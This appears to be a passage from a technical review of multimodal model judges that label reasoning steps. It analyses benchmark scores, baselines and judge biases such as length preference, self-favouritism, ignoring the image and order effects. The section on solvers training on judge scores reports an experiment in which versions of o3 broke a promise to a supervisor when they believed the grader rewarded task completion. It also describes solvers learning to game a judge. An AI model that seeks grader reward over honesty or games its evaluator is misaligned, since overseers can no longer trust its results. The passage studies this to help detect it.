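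GPT-4o beats the first baseline by 6.7 points and the second by 16.8. The two Gemini 2.0 models that Ai and colleagues tested scored 72.5 and 72.6 percent, which beats only the second baseline. Whether those two models were useful as judges therefore depends on which baseline applies, and the paper leaves out the detail needed to determine that.

Even with a known baseline, accuracy is a poor measure of how many errors a judge finds, because two judges with the same accuracy can find very different shares of them. Suppose that 21.6 percent of steps are wrong. GPT-4o mislabelled 14.9 percent of all steps. If those were all errors that it missed, its sensitivity was 31 percent, but if they were all false alarms, its sensitivity was 100 percent and its specificity 81 percent.

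#### Difficulty

Ai and colleagues also break the scores down by difficulty. Gemini 2.0's accuracy was 80.2 percent on high-school problems and 56.2 percent on competition problems from OlympiadBench. This drop is more informative than the overall scores because the share of wrong steps in mathematics and physics is about the same for school and competition problems. A judge that passed every step of the competition solutions would have scored at least about 67 percent under either way of computing the baseline, well above Gemini. Some of the drop may come from garbled replies to long solutions, but it is still early evidence that judges were least reliable on the problems where human labels cost the most.

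Comparisons between subjects also need to account for the share of wrong steps. Qwen's 72B model scored 84.1 percent in biology and 77.1 in physics, which Ai and colleagues attribute to biology's reliance on factual knowledge. But biology solutions also contain a smaller share of wrong steps. Based on the paper's percentages, a judge that marked every step correct would score about 80 percent in biology and 78 in physics, which accounts for roughly a third of the gap.

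#### Naming the error

GPT-4o correctly identified the type of 44.9 percent of all errors. It did best on reasoning errors, at 52.9 percent, and worse on visual errors, at only 9.6 percent. If a type counts as correct only when the judge also flags the step, GPT-4o must have flagged at least 44.9 percent of the wrong steps, which narrows the range for its sensitivity.

GPT-4o's 9.6 percent may mean that it passed steps that misread the picture, or that it flagged them but classified them as reasoning errors. A solver that puts the circuit's resistors in series has misread a diagram, but a judge could reasonably call the resulting step a faulty inference. Missing an error is much worse than putting it in the wrong category, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Gemini 2.0 correctly labeled 27 to 28 percent of visual errors despite its lower overall accuracy, and the small models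 that Ai and colleagues trained largely on GPT-4o's own labels got between 25 and 32 percent. These small models are unlikely to have learned to detect errors that GPT-4o couldn't, so its low score probably partly reflects how it categorized errors.

#### Scores below guessing

Some small models scored far below any sensible baseline on ProJudgeBench, probably because many of their replies were unusable (see the previous section). Bad judgment is very unlikely to explain the lowest score, 11.5 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. If the model had labelled every step, reversing its labels would have produced a judge with 88.5 percent accuracy, better than GPT-4o. If it instead returned readable lists for 15 percent of the steps and labelled all of those steps "correct", it would score between 10 and 12 percent.

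We can check this explanation against InternVL2.5-8B, which Wang and colleagues also tested. On their benchmark, it labelled most steps "correct". A judge that does this should score near the always-"correct" baseline on ProJudgeBench, and InternVL2.5-8B scored 25.6 percent. Ai and colleagues don't say how they scored replies that broke the required format.

An unusable reply is still a failure, since it leaves someone without labels. But a better prompt or a second attempt can often fix it, and poor judgment is harder to fix, so papers should report unusable replies separately from wrong judgments. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which tests judges on records of AI agents at work, does so for OpenAI's o3, which gave invalid replies in 15 of 311 cases under one condition.

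### PRMBench-V and inserted errors

PRMBench-V, which Chan and colleagues presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in July 2026, tests judges on errors that GPT-4o inserted into sound solutions. It covers nine types of error for each of 907 mathematics and science questions, for a total of 8,163 cases.

Gemini-1.5-Pro had the highest strict accuracy, at 0.34, followed by Gemini-2.0-Flash at 0.33. GPT-4o scored 0.27, slightly below the open InternVL-3-78B at 0.28. Chan and colleagues put typical precision and recall at around 60 percent, so most judges found some of the errors in a trace but not all. Precision tended to be higher than recall, so missed errors were generally more common than false alarms.

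A judge with a strict accuracy of 0.34 can still label most steps correctly. Most of these traces have fewer than ten steps, and a judge that labelled each step correctly about 89 percent of the time would get all the steps right in about 34 percent of nine-step traces.

Scores vary greatly by error type. Gemini-1.5-Pro got 0.76 on steps that use a rule from the wrong domain, but 0.30 on misread images and 0.18 on steps that leave out a necessary condition. It got 0.21 on redundant steps, which can be true, so a judge that looks for false statements would accept them and be marked wrong. The overall score therefore depends both on how well a judge finds errors and on whether it shares the benchmark's definition of an error. Someone who only wants to know whether the steps are true would do better to use the scores for each type.

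Two trained process reward models, URSA-RM-8B and MM-PRM, got 0.16 and 0.14. These models return scores instead of verdicts, so Chan and colleagues flagged the lowest-scoring steps, exactly as many as the answer key marked wrong. This gave the trained models an advantage, because the prompted judges had to work out the number of errors themselves. Choosing one step at random from a nine-step trace with a single error would succeed 11 percent of the time, so the trained models' results are not far above chance.

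#### Does a better score lead to better selection?

Chan and colleagues also checked whether a judge's score on PRMBench-V predicts how well it picks correct solutions. They had two solvers write 16 solutions to each problem in a set called MMK12 and used different judges to pick the best one. The judges' PRMBench-V scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the accuracy of the solutions they chose, for both solvers.

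This supports the test, with some reservations. The correlation rests on only seven judges, so its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.3 to 0.98. The judges range from 4 billion to 78 billion parameters, so general ability could account for both results. MMK12 also supplied 358 of the benchmark's 907 questions. Finally, the judges chose solutions by scoring each one as a whole for each type of error, without labelling any steps. The result therefore shows that models that are good at finding inserted errors are also good at grading solutions, but not that finding the wrong steps is what makes the grades better.

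### Scores of newer models

All of these results are for models from 2024 and early 2025. A search in December 2026 found no scores on the three benchmarks for the leading models of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. The newest scores it found are for slightly older models or come from related tests.

In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran several newer models on VisualProcessBench. The table shows their macro F1 scores alongside the original ones.

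| Judge | Original test, 2025 | *Grounding the Score*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 62.3 | |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | | 58.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | | 62.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | 67.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best of the general models and scores about the same as the invented judges above. The two models that appear in both columns scored three to four points lower in the newer test, probably because the prompt was different. Gemini's lead over the older models may therefore be somewhat larger than the table suggests. Qwen3-VL-235B hardly improved on its predecessor.

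Judges make some of their mistakes because they misread the image. Wang, Guan and colleagues describe a trained judge that approved a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that did not exist. Their method lists the visual facts each step relies on, has a separate model extract facts from the image, and compares the two lists. Where they don't match, the method moves the judge's verdicts on image-dependent steps towards neutral. The judge also sees the extracted facts. The method raised Qwen3-VL-235B's score from 58.5 to 65.5, evidently because the model reasoned better than it read images, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's only from 67.1 to 68.6. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained for use with the method scored 67.5. VRPRM, the trained judge described in the previous section that reasons before it labels, had already reached 69.2.

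The best published scores on this benchmark are in the high sixties, from a general model released in 2025 and from small trained judges. These scores are well above guessing, but a judge at this level still makes many mistakes of one kind or the other.

#### Finding a single inserted error

Two newer tests with images don't require the judge to label every step. In one of them, *PRISM-Bench* (Qian, Wan and Zhao, 2025), the judge has to find the first wrong step. The test uses 1,027 visual puzzles from the Chinese civil service examination, and o3 rewrote each solution from a random step onwards so that it contained one error. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of 23 models, at 60.9 percent, and the open Gemma 3 27B came within half a point of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 53.2 percent, and o3 found only 52.1 percent of the errors it had written.

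People did much better. Annotators who had no part in building the benchmark marked the same first error as the answer key in 438 of 473 cases, or 92.6 percent.

Claude Opus 4.5 solved only about a third of the same puzzles, so it found errors in many solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve. This is encouraging for using judges on hard problems, but the errors may have been easy to spot for other reasons.

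*MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge can name the type of an error, but doesn't require the judge to locate it. GPT-5 put one error into each of 1,997 solutions in science, mathematics and data analysis. The judge then classifies the error as a visual error, a reasoning error, a misunderstanding of the question or a misuse of knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro was right 66.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.2 64.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 61.0 percent. Human experts were right between 76 and 90 percent of the time.

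The paper compares these scores with random choice, which would score 23.5 percent. A stricter baseline is a judge that always answers "misuse of knowledge", which would score 44.1 percent because that category accounts for that share of the errors. Both Llama 4 models and one of the Qwen models scored below this stricter baseline.

#### Models of 2026 on tests without images

The clearest evidence about 2026 models comes from text. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested several of them on Hard2Verify, the set of olympiad-level solutions that took experts about 2.5 hours each to annotate. In judging single steps, GPT-5.4 had a balanced F1 (a related measure) of 83.9, compared with 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

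This is a strong result for GPT-5.4 on traces that are very expensive for people to mark, but frontier models differ too much to be treated as a group. Claude Opus 4.6's flags were usually right, with 81.7 percent precision, but its recall was only 62.5 percent, so it missed more than a third of the faulty steps. GPT-5.4's precision and recall were both in the high 70s to low 80s. A buyer who chose a judge by its general reputation could easily have picked the one that missed more errors. The traces contain no images, however, and the VisualProcessBench results show that a judge can reason well and still misread a diagram.

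*Auditing Failure Attribution* tests longer records, in which an AI agent works through 30 numbered steps, one of which contains an inserted error. Claude Sonnet 5 found the right step in 57.2 percent of cases. When it was wrong, it named a later step 105 times out of 133. GPT-4.1 showed the same tendency, and the late guesses fell a median of eight steps after the error. Both models seem to have noticed the consequences of a mistake without tracing them to the source. A measure that credits only the exact step treats a late guess the same as a random one, although a person who read backwards from the named step would eventually find the error.

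The wording of the prompt also affected scores. With the benchmark's own prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 51.4 percent instead of 57.2, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.8 instead of 58.8. Many of the gaps between models are no larger than these differences, so a ranking of judges partly reflects how well the prompt suits each model.

### Natural and inserted errors

VisualProcessBench and ProJudgeBench use mistakes that solvers made, while PRMBench-V, PRISM-Bench and MMErroR use mistakes that a model inserted on request. The main advantage of inserted mistakes is that the answer key is nearly certain, because the researchers know what was changed and where. For solvers' own mistakes, the key is only as good as the annotators, who spent about 42 seconds on each step in VisualProcessBench, so a judge that disagrees with the key is sometimes right.

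The wording of an inserted error can reveal it, though. In one example from *PRISM-Bench*, the altered step says that two creases "both cut across the same general area of the paper" and can therefore count as parallel. A judge can reject that step without seeing the creases. It could do well on such items by looking for strange wording, but it would then miss the error when a solver misreads a graph and describes it fluently and confidently.

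VisualProcessBench seems harder to do well on without visual information. When Wang, Guan and colleagues removed both the image and the extracted facts from their trained judge's input, its macro F1 fell from 67.5 to 48.2, which is no better than guessing.

The selection of cases also makes inserted errors cleaner than natural ones. Chan and colleagues removed the last step of each sound solution and kept only the solutions that three models could all finish correctly. This is a sensible way to discard faulty solutions, but it also discards problems that confuse current models, where a judge is most likely to fail. Shi and colleagues began with 10,000 cases and removed every one whose error was ambiguous or could belong to more than one type, although ambiguous errors are common in real traces.

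A more serious gap is that every trace in *PRISM-Bench* and *MMErroR*, and every one of PRMBench-V's 8,163 cases, contains an error. These tests therefore can't measure how often a judge finds fault with a fully correct solution. PRMBench-V does penalize false alarms on the correct steps of flawed traces, but a judge may behave differently when a trace has no errors.

#### When errors are rare

False alarms matter more as solvers improve. The middling judge catches half of the wrong steps and passes 80 percent of the correct ones. On VisualProcessBench, where 31.7 percent of steps are wrong, 54 percent of its flags are right. If a better solver got only 5 percent of its steps wrong and the judge's rates stayed the same, the judge would catch 25 of the 50 errors in 1,000 steps and also flag 190 of the 950 correct steps. Only 12 percent of its flags would then be right.

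The older benchmarks use traces from 2024 solvers, and newer solvers make fewer mistakes, so precision and F1 scores from those benchmarks won't carry over to newer traces. Sensitivity and specificity carry over better, because sensitivity is calculated only from wrong steps and specificity only from correct ones. They can still change, since a strong solver's few errors are probably subtler than a weak one's. A gold set should therefore come from the solvers the judge will mark. It also needs enough wrong steps to measure sensitivity. With a 5 percent error rate, 100 traces of nine steps contain only about 45 wrong steps.

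Neutral steps cause a smaller version of the same problem. VisualProcessBench excludes 2,674 of them from the score, so a judge isn't penalized for flagging "now find CD" as an error. In real use, the traces still contain those steps. If the middling judge flagged neutral steps as often as it flags correct ones, it would raise about 535 false alarms that the benchmark doesn't count.

### When the judge knows the answer

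The judges on ProJudgeBench receive the correct final answer, while the trained judges on VisualProcessBench get only the image, the question and the steps. This changes what the scores mean, because a judge given the correct answer can detect that a trace with a wrong final answer contains an error without checking the steps. For example, if the judge is given 4,320 joules as the answer to the circuit problem, it can tell that a solution ending in 16 joules contains an error.

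*MMErroR* gives a rough idea of how much it helps a judge to know that a solution contains a mistake. Shi and colleagues ran the test a second time with "no error" as an extra option, so the judges no longer had this knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 66.7 to 61.4 percent, GPT-5.2 from 64.3 to 58.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 61.0 to 55.2, so knowing that an error existed had added five to six points. Giving the judge the correct answer can help more, because the judge can also check its own solution against it.

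It is much less useful for a trace like the triangle solution, which reaches the right answer through a wrong step. Few of the tests above report results for such solutions separately, although M-JudgeBench, the benchmark in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026), has a category for them.

Whether to give a judge the correct answer during testing depends on how the judge will be used. ProJudgeBench supplies the answer, which is realistic for comparing solvers on a benchmark, where the answers are known. But when a judge checks a model's reasoning on a new problem, no answer is available, so its accuracy with the answer would overstate how well it will do. People are also most likely to need an expert for problems without known answers. To estimate a judge's performance on them, researchers can use solved problems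 of similar difficulty and give the answers to the people who label the gold set but not to the judge.

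## Systematic errors of model judges and how to test for them

If a judge mislabels steps at random and at the same rate for every solver, the solvers' scores move closer together but stay in the right order, and judging more traces makes that order clearer. A judge that keeps making the same kind of mistake can put the solvers in the wrong order, however many traces it marks.

Suppose two solvers each get 80 percent of their steps right. A judge that passes 90 percent of correct steps and catches 70 percent of wrong ones will pass 78 percent of each solver's steps. Now suppose one solver belongs to the judge's own model family, and the judge catches only half of that solver's wrong steps. Its pass rate rises to 82 percent, a four-point lead even though the two solvers are equally accurate. With 100 steps from each solver, chance alone typically shifts the gap by five or six points, so the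 lead could easily be dismissed as noise. With 10,000 steps each, chance shifts it by only about half a point, so the false lead looks like a real difference between the solvers.

Running the same judge repeatedly doesn't solve this either. Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *MR. Judge*, trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to reason before choosing the best response to a question about an image. On a test of paired responses, a single run was right 75.5 percent of the time and a majority vote over ten runs was right 79.5 percent of the time, which removed only about a sixth of the errors.

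### Easy and hard comparisons in M-JudgeBench

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (March 2026) separates several of these errors. Its benchmark, M-JudgeBench, has 3,712 pairs of solutions to problems with images, divided into ten subtasks. The judge picks the better solution in each pair, so guessing would score 50 percent. Correctness of the final answer takes priority, and most of the judges had to reply with only a verdict.

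| The pair | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 with thinking | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean trace, or a copy that misreads the image | 99.2 | 96.8 | 93.5 |
| Clean trace, or a copy with a faulty inference | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.1 |
| Clean trace, or a copy with a slip such as a misspelling | 92.5 | 82.1 | 83.7 |
| Right and wrong short traces from different models | 87.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 |
| Right and wrong short traces from the same model | 73.6 | 56.7 | 56.1 |
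| Right and wrong long traces from different models | 72.5 | 62.6 | 59.2 |
| Right and wrong long traces from the same model | 70.0 | 58.5 | 54.6 |
| Right long trace, wrong short trace | 74.5 | 72.0 | 79.4 |
| Right short trace, wrong long trace | 61.2 | 47.4 | 33.5 |
| Right answer without reasoning, wrong trace | 23.3 | 20.6 | 4.4 |

In the top three rows, the two texts are nearly identical, so the judge can compare them to find the altered words. The problems are also fairly easy, since the researchers chose ones that several models had consistently answered correctly. In one example, the clean trace describes a person in a family tree as an affected daughter. The altered copy calls this person a son, but its later lines still call the same person female. A judge can reject the copy for contradicting itself without looking at the family tree.

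The design of the test explains much of the low scores in the last row. The researchers built these pairs from problems that every model they sampled had failed. With no correct trace to use, they paired a bare correct answer, such as "Final Answer: X", with a strong model's wrong working. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 were among the sampled models, so they were judging problems they had already got wrong. Someone who can't solve a problem has some reason to prefer a page of plausible working to an unexplained answer. The best score in this row, 35.5 percent, came from LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, a small, old model that scored close to chance on the other nine subtasks.

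These pairs also lower overall accuracy, from 79 to 64.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 66 to 50.4 percent for GPT-4.1. The reported percentages imply that there are 960 such pairs, about a quarter of the benchmark.

The row therefore shows how judges behave when they don't know the answer, not that they prefer fluent writing to an answer they know to be right. The three judges in the table chose the fluent wrong trace between 77 and 96 percent of the time. Problems beyond the judge's ability are often the ones where expert labels cost most, so the result matters to anyone who hopes to save that money.

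### Leniency towards wrong steps

In the step-level tests of the previous section, many judges missed errors more often than they raised false alarms. M-JudgeBench suggests that they could recognize many of the errors they miss. There, GPT-4o picked the clean trace over a copy with a visual error 90.3 percent of the time. In ProJudgeBench, where it had no clean copy for comparison, it correctly identified only 9.6 percent of visual errors. ProJudgeBench also has harder problems and requires the judge to name the type of error, but part of the gap probably comes from attention, since nothing in an ordinary trace directs the judge to the bad step.

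One way to test a judge for leniency is to have a model insert one error into a copy of each of 100 sound traces, such as published reference solutions, without changing the final answer. Someone should then check that the rest of each copy doesn't give the error away. The judge first grades the clean and altered traces in separate requests, then compares the two traces in each pair. If it flags 50 of the errors when grading traces separately but prefers the clean trace in 90 of the pairs, it is passing many errors that it can recognize. The clean traces are also needed to measure false alarms, because a judge that flags every step would catch all 100 errors.

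A correct final answer can also make a judge lenient about the earlier steps. A simple test is to change only the last line of a trace, from a right answer to a wrong one, and check whether the judge's labels on the earlier steps stay the same, as they should.

### Longer and shorter traces

Two rows of the table compare a short trace with a long one. The short trace is correct in one row and the long trace in the other. Averaging the rates at which a judge picks the longer trace in the two rows shows how often it does so when length is unrelated to correctness. A judge with no length preference would pick the longer trace half the time.

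| Judge | Accuracy on these pairs | How often it picks the longer trace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 73% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 59.7% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.8% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 46% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 58.6% | 32% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o have the same accuracy, but GPT-4.1 strongly favours long traces and GPT-4o slightly favours short ones. If a researcher replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o, a solver that writes long traces could drop several places in a ranking even if its traces stayed the same.

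The long and short traces in these pairs also differ in which models wrote them. All the long ones came from Seed1.6-VL and GLM-4.5V, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 also supplied short ones. Some of a judge's apparent preference for length may therefore be a preference for a model's style.

In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) added filler sentences to 200 responses without changing the content, then had five judges compare each padded version with the original, in both orders. Padding affected the judges more than changing the order did, and some strongly favoured the padded version.

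Developers sometimes build a preference for length into a judge. Pi and colleagues told theirs to weigh harmlessness first, then accuracy, then detail, and to count more detail in a response's favour. Favouring detail makes sense for descriptions of a photograph, but it could reward a solver for padding a proof.

Researchers can test a judge that labels steps by adding true but useless lines to a trace and comparing the labels on the original steps before and after. Any change is an error, so no expert has to decide which steps are correct. Several tests below don't need an expert either, so researchers can run them on expert-level problems and pay only for the model.

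### Favour for the judge's own model family

Ai and colleagues had each judge mark solutions from many solvers. They found that InternVL models were more accurate on solutions from their own series, which they attribute to shared architecture, training data and style of reasoning. Large models also judged small models' solutions more accurately than small models judged theirs. GPT-4o labelled 84.31 percent of MiniCPM-V 2.6's steps correctly, while MiniCPM-V 2.6 labelled 15.69 percent of GPT-4o's steps correctly. The two figures add to exactly 100, which may be a coincidence or a mistake.

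A judge favours its own model family if its scoring mistakes help that family more often than they hurt it. Accuracy doesn't measure the direction of mistakes, so higher accuracy on its own family's outputs doesn't show that a judge favours them. A judge that is better at evaluating those outputs might catch more of their errors and give them lower scores.

Lee and colleagues instead compared the scores that judges gave to responses from three models that also served as judges. They found that judges tended to give their own responses higher scores. A high score for a model's own work isn't proof of bias by itself, because that model's responses may have been better than the others'.

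Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

With expert labels for some traces from each solver, favouritism is easy to calculate:

favour = (judge's score − experts' score, own family) − (judge's score − experts' score, other families)

Suppose the judge accepts 82 percent of the steps written by models in its own family, where experts accept 75 percent, and 78 percent of the steps written by other models, where experts accept 76 percent. Its acceptance rate is too high by 7 percentage points for its own family and by 2 for other models, so its bias toward its own family is 5 percentage points.

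Without experts, a researcher can have judges from two families mark solvers from both. If, after adjusting for each judge's overall strictness, each scores its own family higher than the other judge does, at least one of them is biased. This test gives the sum of the two judges' favouritism, so it can't show which judge is responsible. The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a different family than any of the solvers. This is harder with a trained judge, which may inherit the preferences of the model that labelled its data. For example, GPT-4o labelled most of ProJudge-173k, so judges trained on it may favour GPT-4o's style.

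### Neglect of the image

A judge of multimodal reasoning can also mark a trace without properly using the picture. Lee and colleagues tested 26 models for this. Each judge scored a response from 1 to 10, then scored the same response again after the researchers had removed or replaced part of the evidence. The questions were written so that nobody could answer them without the image. With y as the original score and ŷ as the new one, the measure is:

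bias deviation = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) ÷ (y − 1), for responses with y above 1

A fall from 9 to 1 counts as 1, a fall from 9 to 5 as 0.5, and no fall as 0. When essential evidence is missing, a high value is good. All the judges named in this table except GPT-4.1 mini reasoned before scoring.

| Judge | Black image | Question removed | Both | Unrelated question | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
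| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| o3 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

With a black rectangle in place of the picture, GPT-5.1 typically still gave about 7.5 to a response it had scored 9. Nearly every judge detected a question that didn't match the response, but many missed an image that didn't match. In one case, Lee and colleagues replaced a financial report with a picture of elephants. The judge flagged the picture as unrelated but dismissed the mismatch and graded the arithmetic, even though its numbers could only have come from the report.

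Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were all released in late 2025, so a recent release doesn't guarantee that a judge uses the image. General ability doesn't guarantee it either, since o3 is a strong reasoner but did poorly.

The judges had to give a number even when they couldn't judge the response, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test on three judges with "N/A" as an option. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL-8B chose it in nearly half the cases where the image, the question or both were missing. When they gave a score instead, they were as uncritical as before. LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained specifically to evaluate responses, rarely used the option. The "cannot tell" label suggested earlier is therefore worth having, but judges will still score some responses they can't assess.

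An evaluator can apply this test to step labels by running the judge on the same traces with the real image, a black image, and an image from another problem, then comparing the labels on steps that depend on the picture. If the judge accepts "the diagram shows the two resistors in series" in all three conditions, it isn't checking the diagram. At the 4.6 cents per trace calculated earlier, the two extra runs on 100 traces would cost $9.20.

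### Order of presentation

When a judge compares two solutions, their order can affect its choice. Lee and colleagues showed five judges the same 200 pairs in both orders and checked whether each judge kept its preference. Consistency varied widely between models, so a researcher can't assume that a particular judge is unaffected by order.

Running each pair in both orders reveals position bias, and accepting a verdict only when the judge picks the same solution twice keeps that bias from deciding the result. Suppose a judge recognizes the better solution in 70 percent of pairs and otherwise picks whichever comes first. If the better solution always comes second, the judge is wrong 30 percent of the time. With both orders, those pairs are left undecided, and a person can settle them. This method does not catch cases where the judge picks the wrong solution in both orders. It doubles the price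 of each comparison, from 4.6 to 9.2 cents in the earlier example, which is still tiny compared with the cost of an expert's time.

A developer who trains a judge can address order bias during training. Pi and colleagues shuffled the candidates and their letters in the training data so that the judge couldn't learn to favour a position. They call the shuffling essential but give no figure for its effect.

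A judge that labels the steps of a single trace has no second candidate, but its prompt may still include a reference solution before or after the trace. A quick check is to swap the reference and the trace. If the labels change, the order is affecting the results.

### Errors that the judge makes itself

A judge that misreads a diagram the same way the solver does will accept the misreading and everything that follows from it. Ai and colleagues tested two models for this problem by comparing how often each made a type of error as a solver with how well it detected that type as a judge.

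Both models often misread images and were poor at catching misreadings. They also made many calculation errors but were fairly good at catching those. They seldom made knowledge errors and seldom caught them. This suggests that how often a model makes a type of error is a poor guide to how well it will catch that type, though the evidence is thin because it covers only two models and five types of error.

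Whether a step is easier to check than to write may better predict where a judge will fail. A judge can check a multiplication by redoing it from the text, but to check a reading of a graph, it has to read the graph again, relying on the same ability to read images that may have failed the first time. If so, judges are weakest at catching errors specific to problems with images.

To test whether a judge misses more wrong steps on problems it cannot solve, evaluators can have it attempt the problems in a human-labelled sample before it sees any traces. They can then compare the share of wrong steps it catches on the problems it solved with the share it catches on those it failed. If it catches 80 percent on the problems it solved and 45 percent on the rest, a sensible rule is to send the problems it fails to a person. The sample needs enough wrong steps in both groups, and expert-level problems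 are the most likely to be ones the judge fails.

### When solvers train on the judge's scores

All these errors become more harmful when developers use a judge's scores as rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge gives long traces higher scores, the trained model will tend to write longer ones. If the judge gives too little weight to the image, fluent descriptions of things that aren't there will score as high as accurate ones.

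The solver may also learn, more generally, to work out what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

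| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader changed its behaviour by 16 percentage points early in training and by 78 points late in training. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

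These experiments used coding tasks without images, and nobody has shown the same effect in a solver trained on a multimodal judge's scores. But the results from the late version of o3 suggest that a judge that did well on ordinary traces may do much worse on traces from a solver that has learned to get high scores from it.

Developers can watch for this by having experts score a few dozen traces at regular intervals during training. If the judge's scores keep rising while the experts' scores stay flat, the solver is learning to get higher scores from the judge without reasoning better. Paying the experts offsets some of the savings from replacing human annotators.

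### Remedies and their measured effects

#### Balanced training data

The M-JudgeBench paper also uses a method called Judge-MCTS to build training data meant to counter length preference. The method explores many continuations of a solution, step by step, and collects short and long traces that reach correct and incorrect answers. It then pairs correct traces of each length with incorrect traces of each length, so length doesn't predict which trace is better.

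Qwen3-VL-4B was first trained on 142,000 pairs from public collections, which raised its score on an existing test, VL-RewardBench, from 61.8 to 75.9 percent. But on M-JudgeBench's pairs of unequal length, the trained model picked the shorter trace 96 percent of the time, up from 68 percent. Its VL-RewardBench score didn't reveal that it was close to always choosing the shorter trace.

Reinforcement learning on a mix of Judge-MCTS and public pairs brought this figure back down to 69 percent. The new data therefore reversed the increase caused by the public data but did not remove the model's original preference for short traces.

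Overall accuracy on M-JudgeBench improved more. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 51 or 52 percent (the paper's tables differ slightly) to about 63 percent. Roughly three quarters of that gain came from the pairs with a bare correct answer, where its score rose from 3 to 36 percent. On the other nine subtasks together, it improved by only three or four points.

#### Reasoning before judging

Model judges are usually more reliable when they reason before giving a verdict. Lee and colleagues ran three Claude models and one Gemini model with and without reasoning, and compared two Qwen models with versions trained to reason. Average reliability over nine kinds of altered evidence was higher with reasoning in five of the six comparisons, for example rising from 0.815 to 0.858 for Claude Opus 4.5. In the sixth, Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell from 0.738 to 0.655.

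Reasoning can also make a particular bias worse. On M-JudgeBench, it raised GLM-4.5V's overall accuracy from 49.0 to 52.8 percent, but the model also picked the longer trace more often, in 68 percent of pairs of unequal length, up from 59 percent. Anyone who turns on reasoning should rerun the bias tests, even if overall accuracy improves.

Reasoning before giving a verdict seems to help trained judges most when the task changes. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained judges on single images, then tested them on choosing the safer of two. The untrained model had a macro F1 of 73.1. Ordinary training on example verdicts lowered this to 49.4, while reinforcement learning that required reasoning first raised it to 82.2. These judges evaluated images, not reasoning traces, but a step judge could easily have the same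 problem when a new solver formats its work differently.

#### Prompts that require a look at the image

Lee and colleagues also changed the prompt so that the judge had to inspect the question, image and response separately before scoring. Average reliability rose from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini, but hardly changed for LLaVA-Critic-7B. The judges became better at detecting missing or mismatched evidence, but their scores became less stable under harmless changes such as flipping the image. The reliability gain is modest, but it requires only a longer prompt and perhaps a longer reply.

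### Human annotators have biases too

A fair assessment of model judges should compare their errors with those people make. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), a text-only study that Lee and colleagues cite, tested human and model judges on altered answers and found both vulnerable to varying degrees. People in particular tended to overlook factual errors and favour answers with attractive formatting.

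Researchers who collect human labels already plan for such biases, for example by telling annotators to ignore length and position or by withholding reference solutions, but neither precaution is guaranteed to eliminate the bias.

Several of the tests above also work on human annotators. An annotator can mark the same pair twice, weeks apart and with the order reversed the second time, or mark a padded and an unpadded version of the same trace. Each repeat by an expert costs another $16.67 at the earlier rate, far more than testing a model.

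Annotators with different training and habits often err in different directions, so adding people can cancel some of their errors, while adding runs of one model mostly repeats its errors. This advantage disappears if annotators see the judge's labels before deciding, because the labels may lead them all to the same mistakes. Showing annotators the labels saves time, but the people who label a gold set should work without them.

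## Whether a model judge can replace an expert

Experts make mistakes and disagree with one another, so to replace one, a model judge only has to be about as good as the next expert a researcher could hire. Studies of model judges often don't show even that much, though the people who cite them often need a stronger result.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The judge agrees with experts on average. | Scores from the judge and from experts for the same traces |
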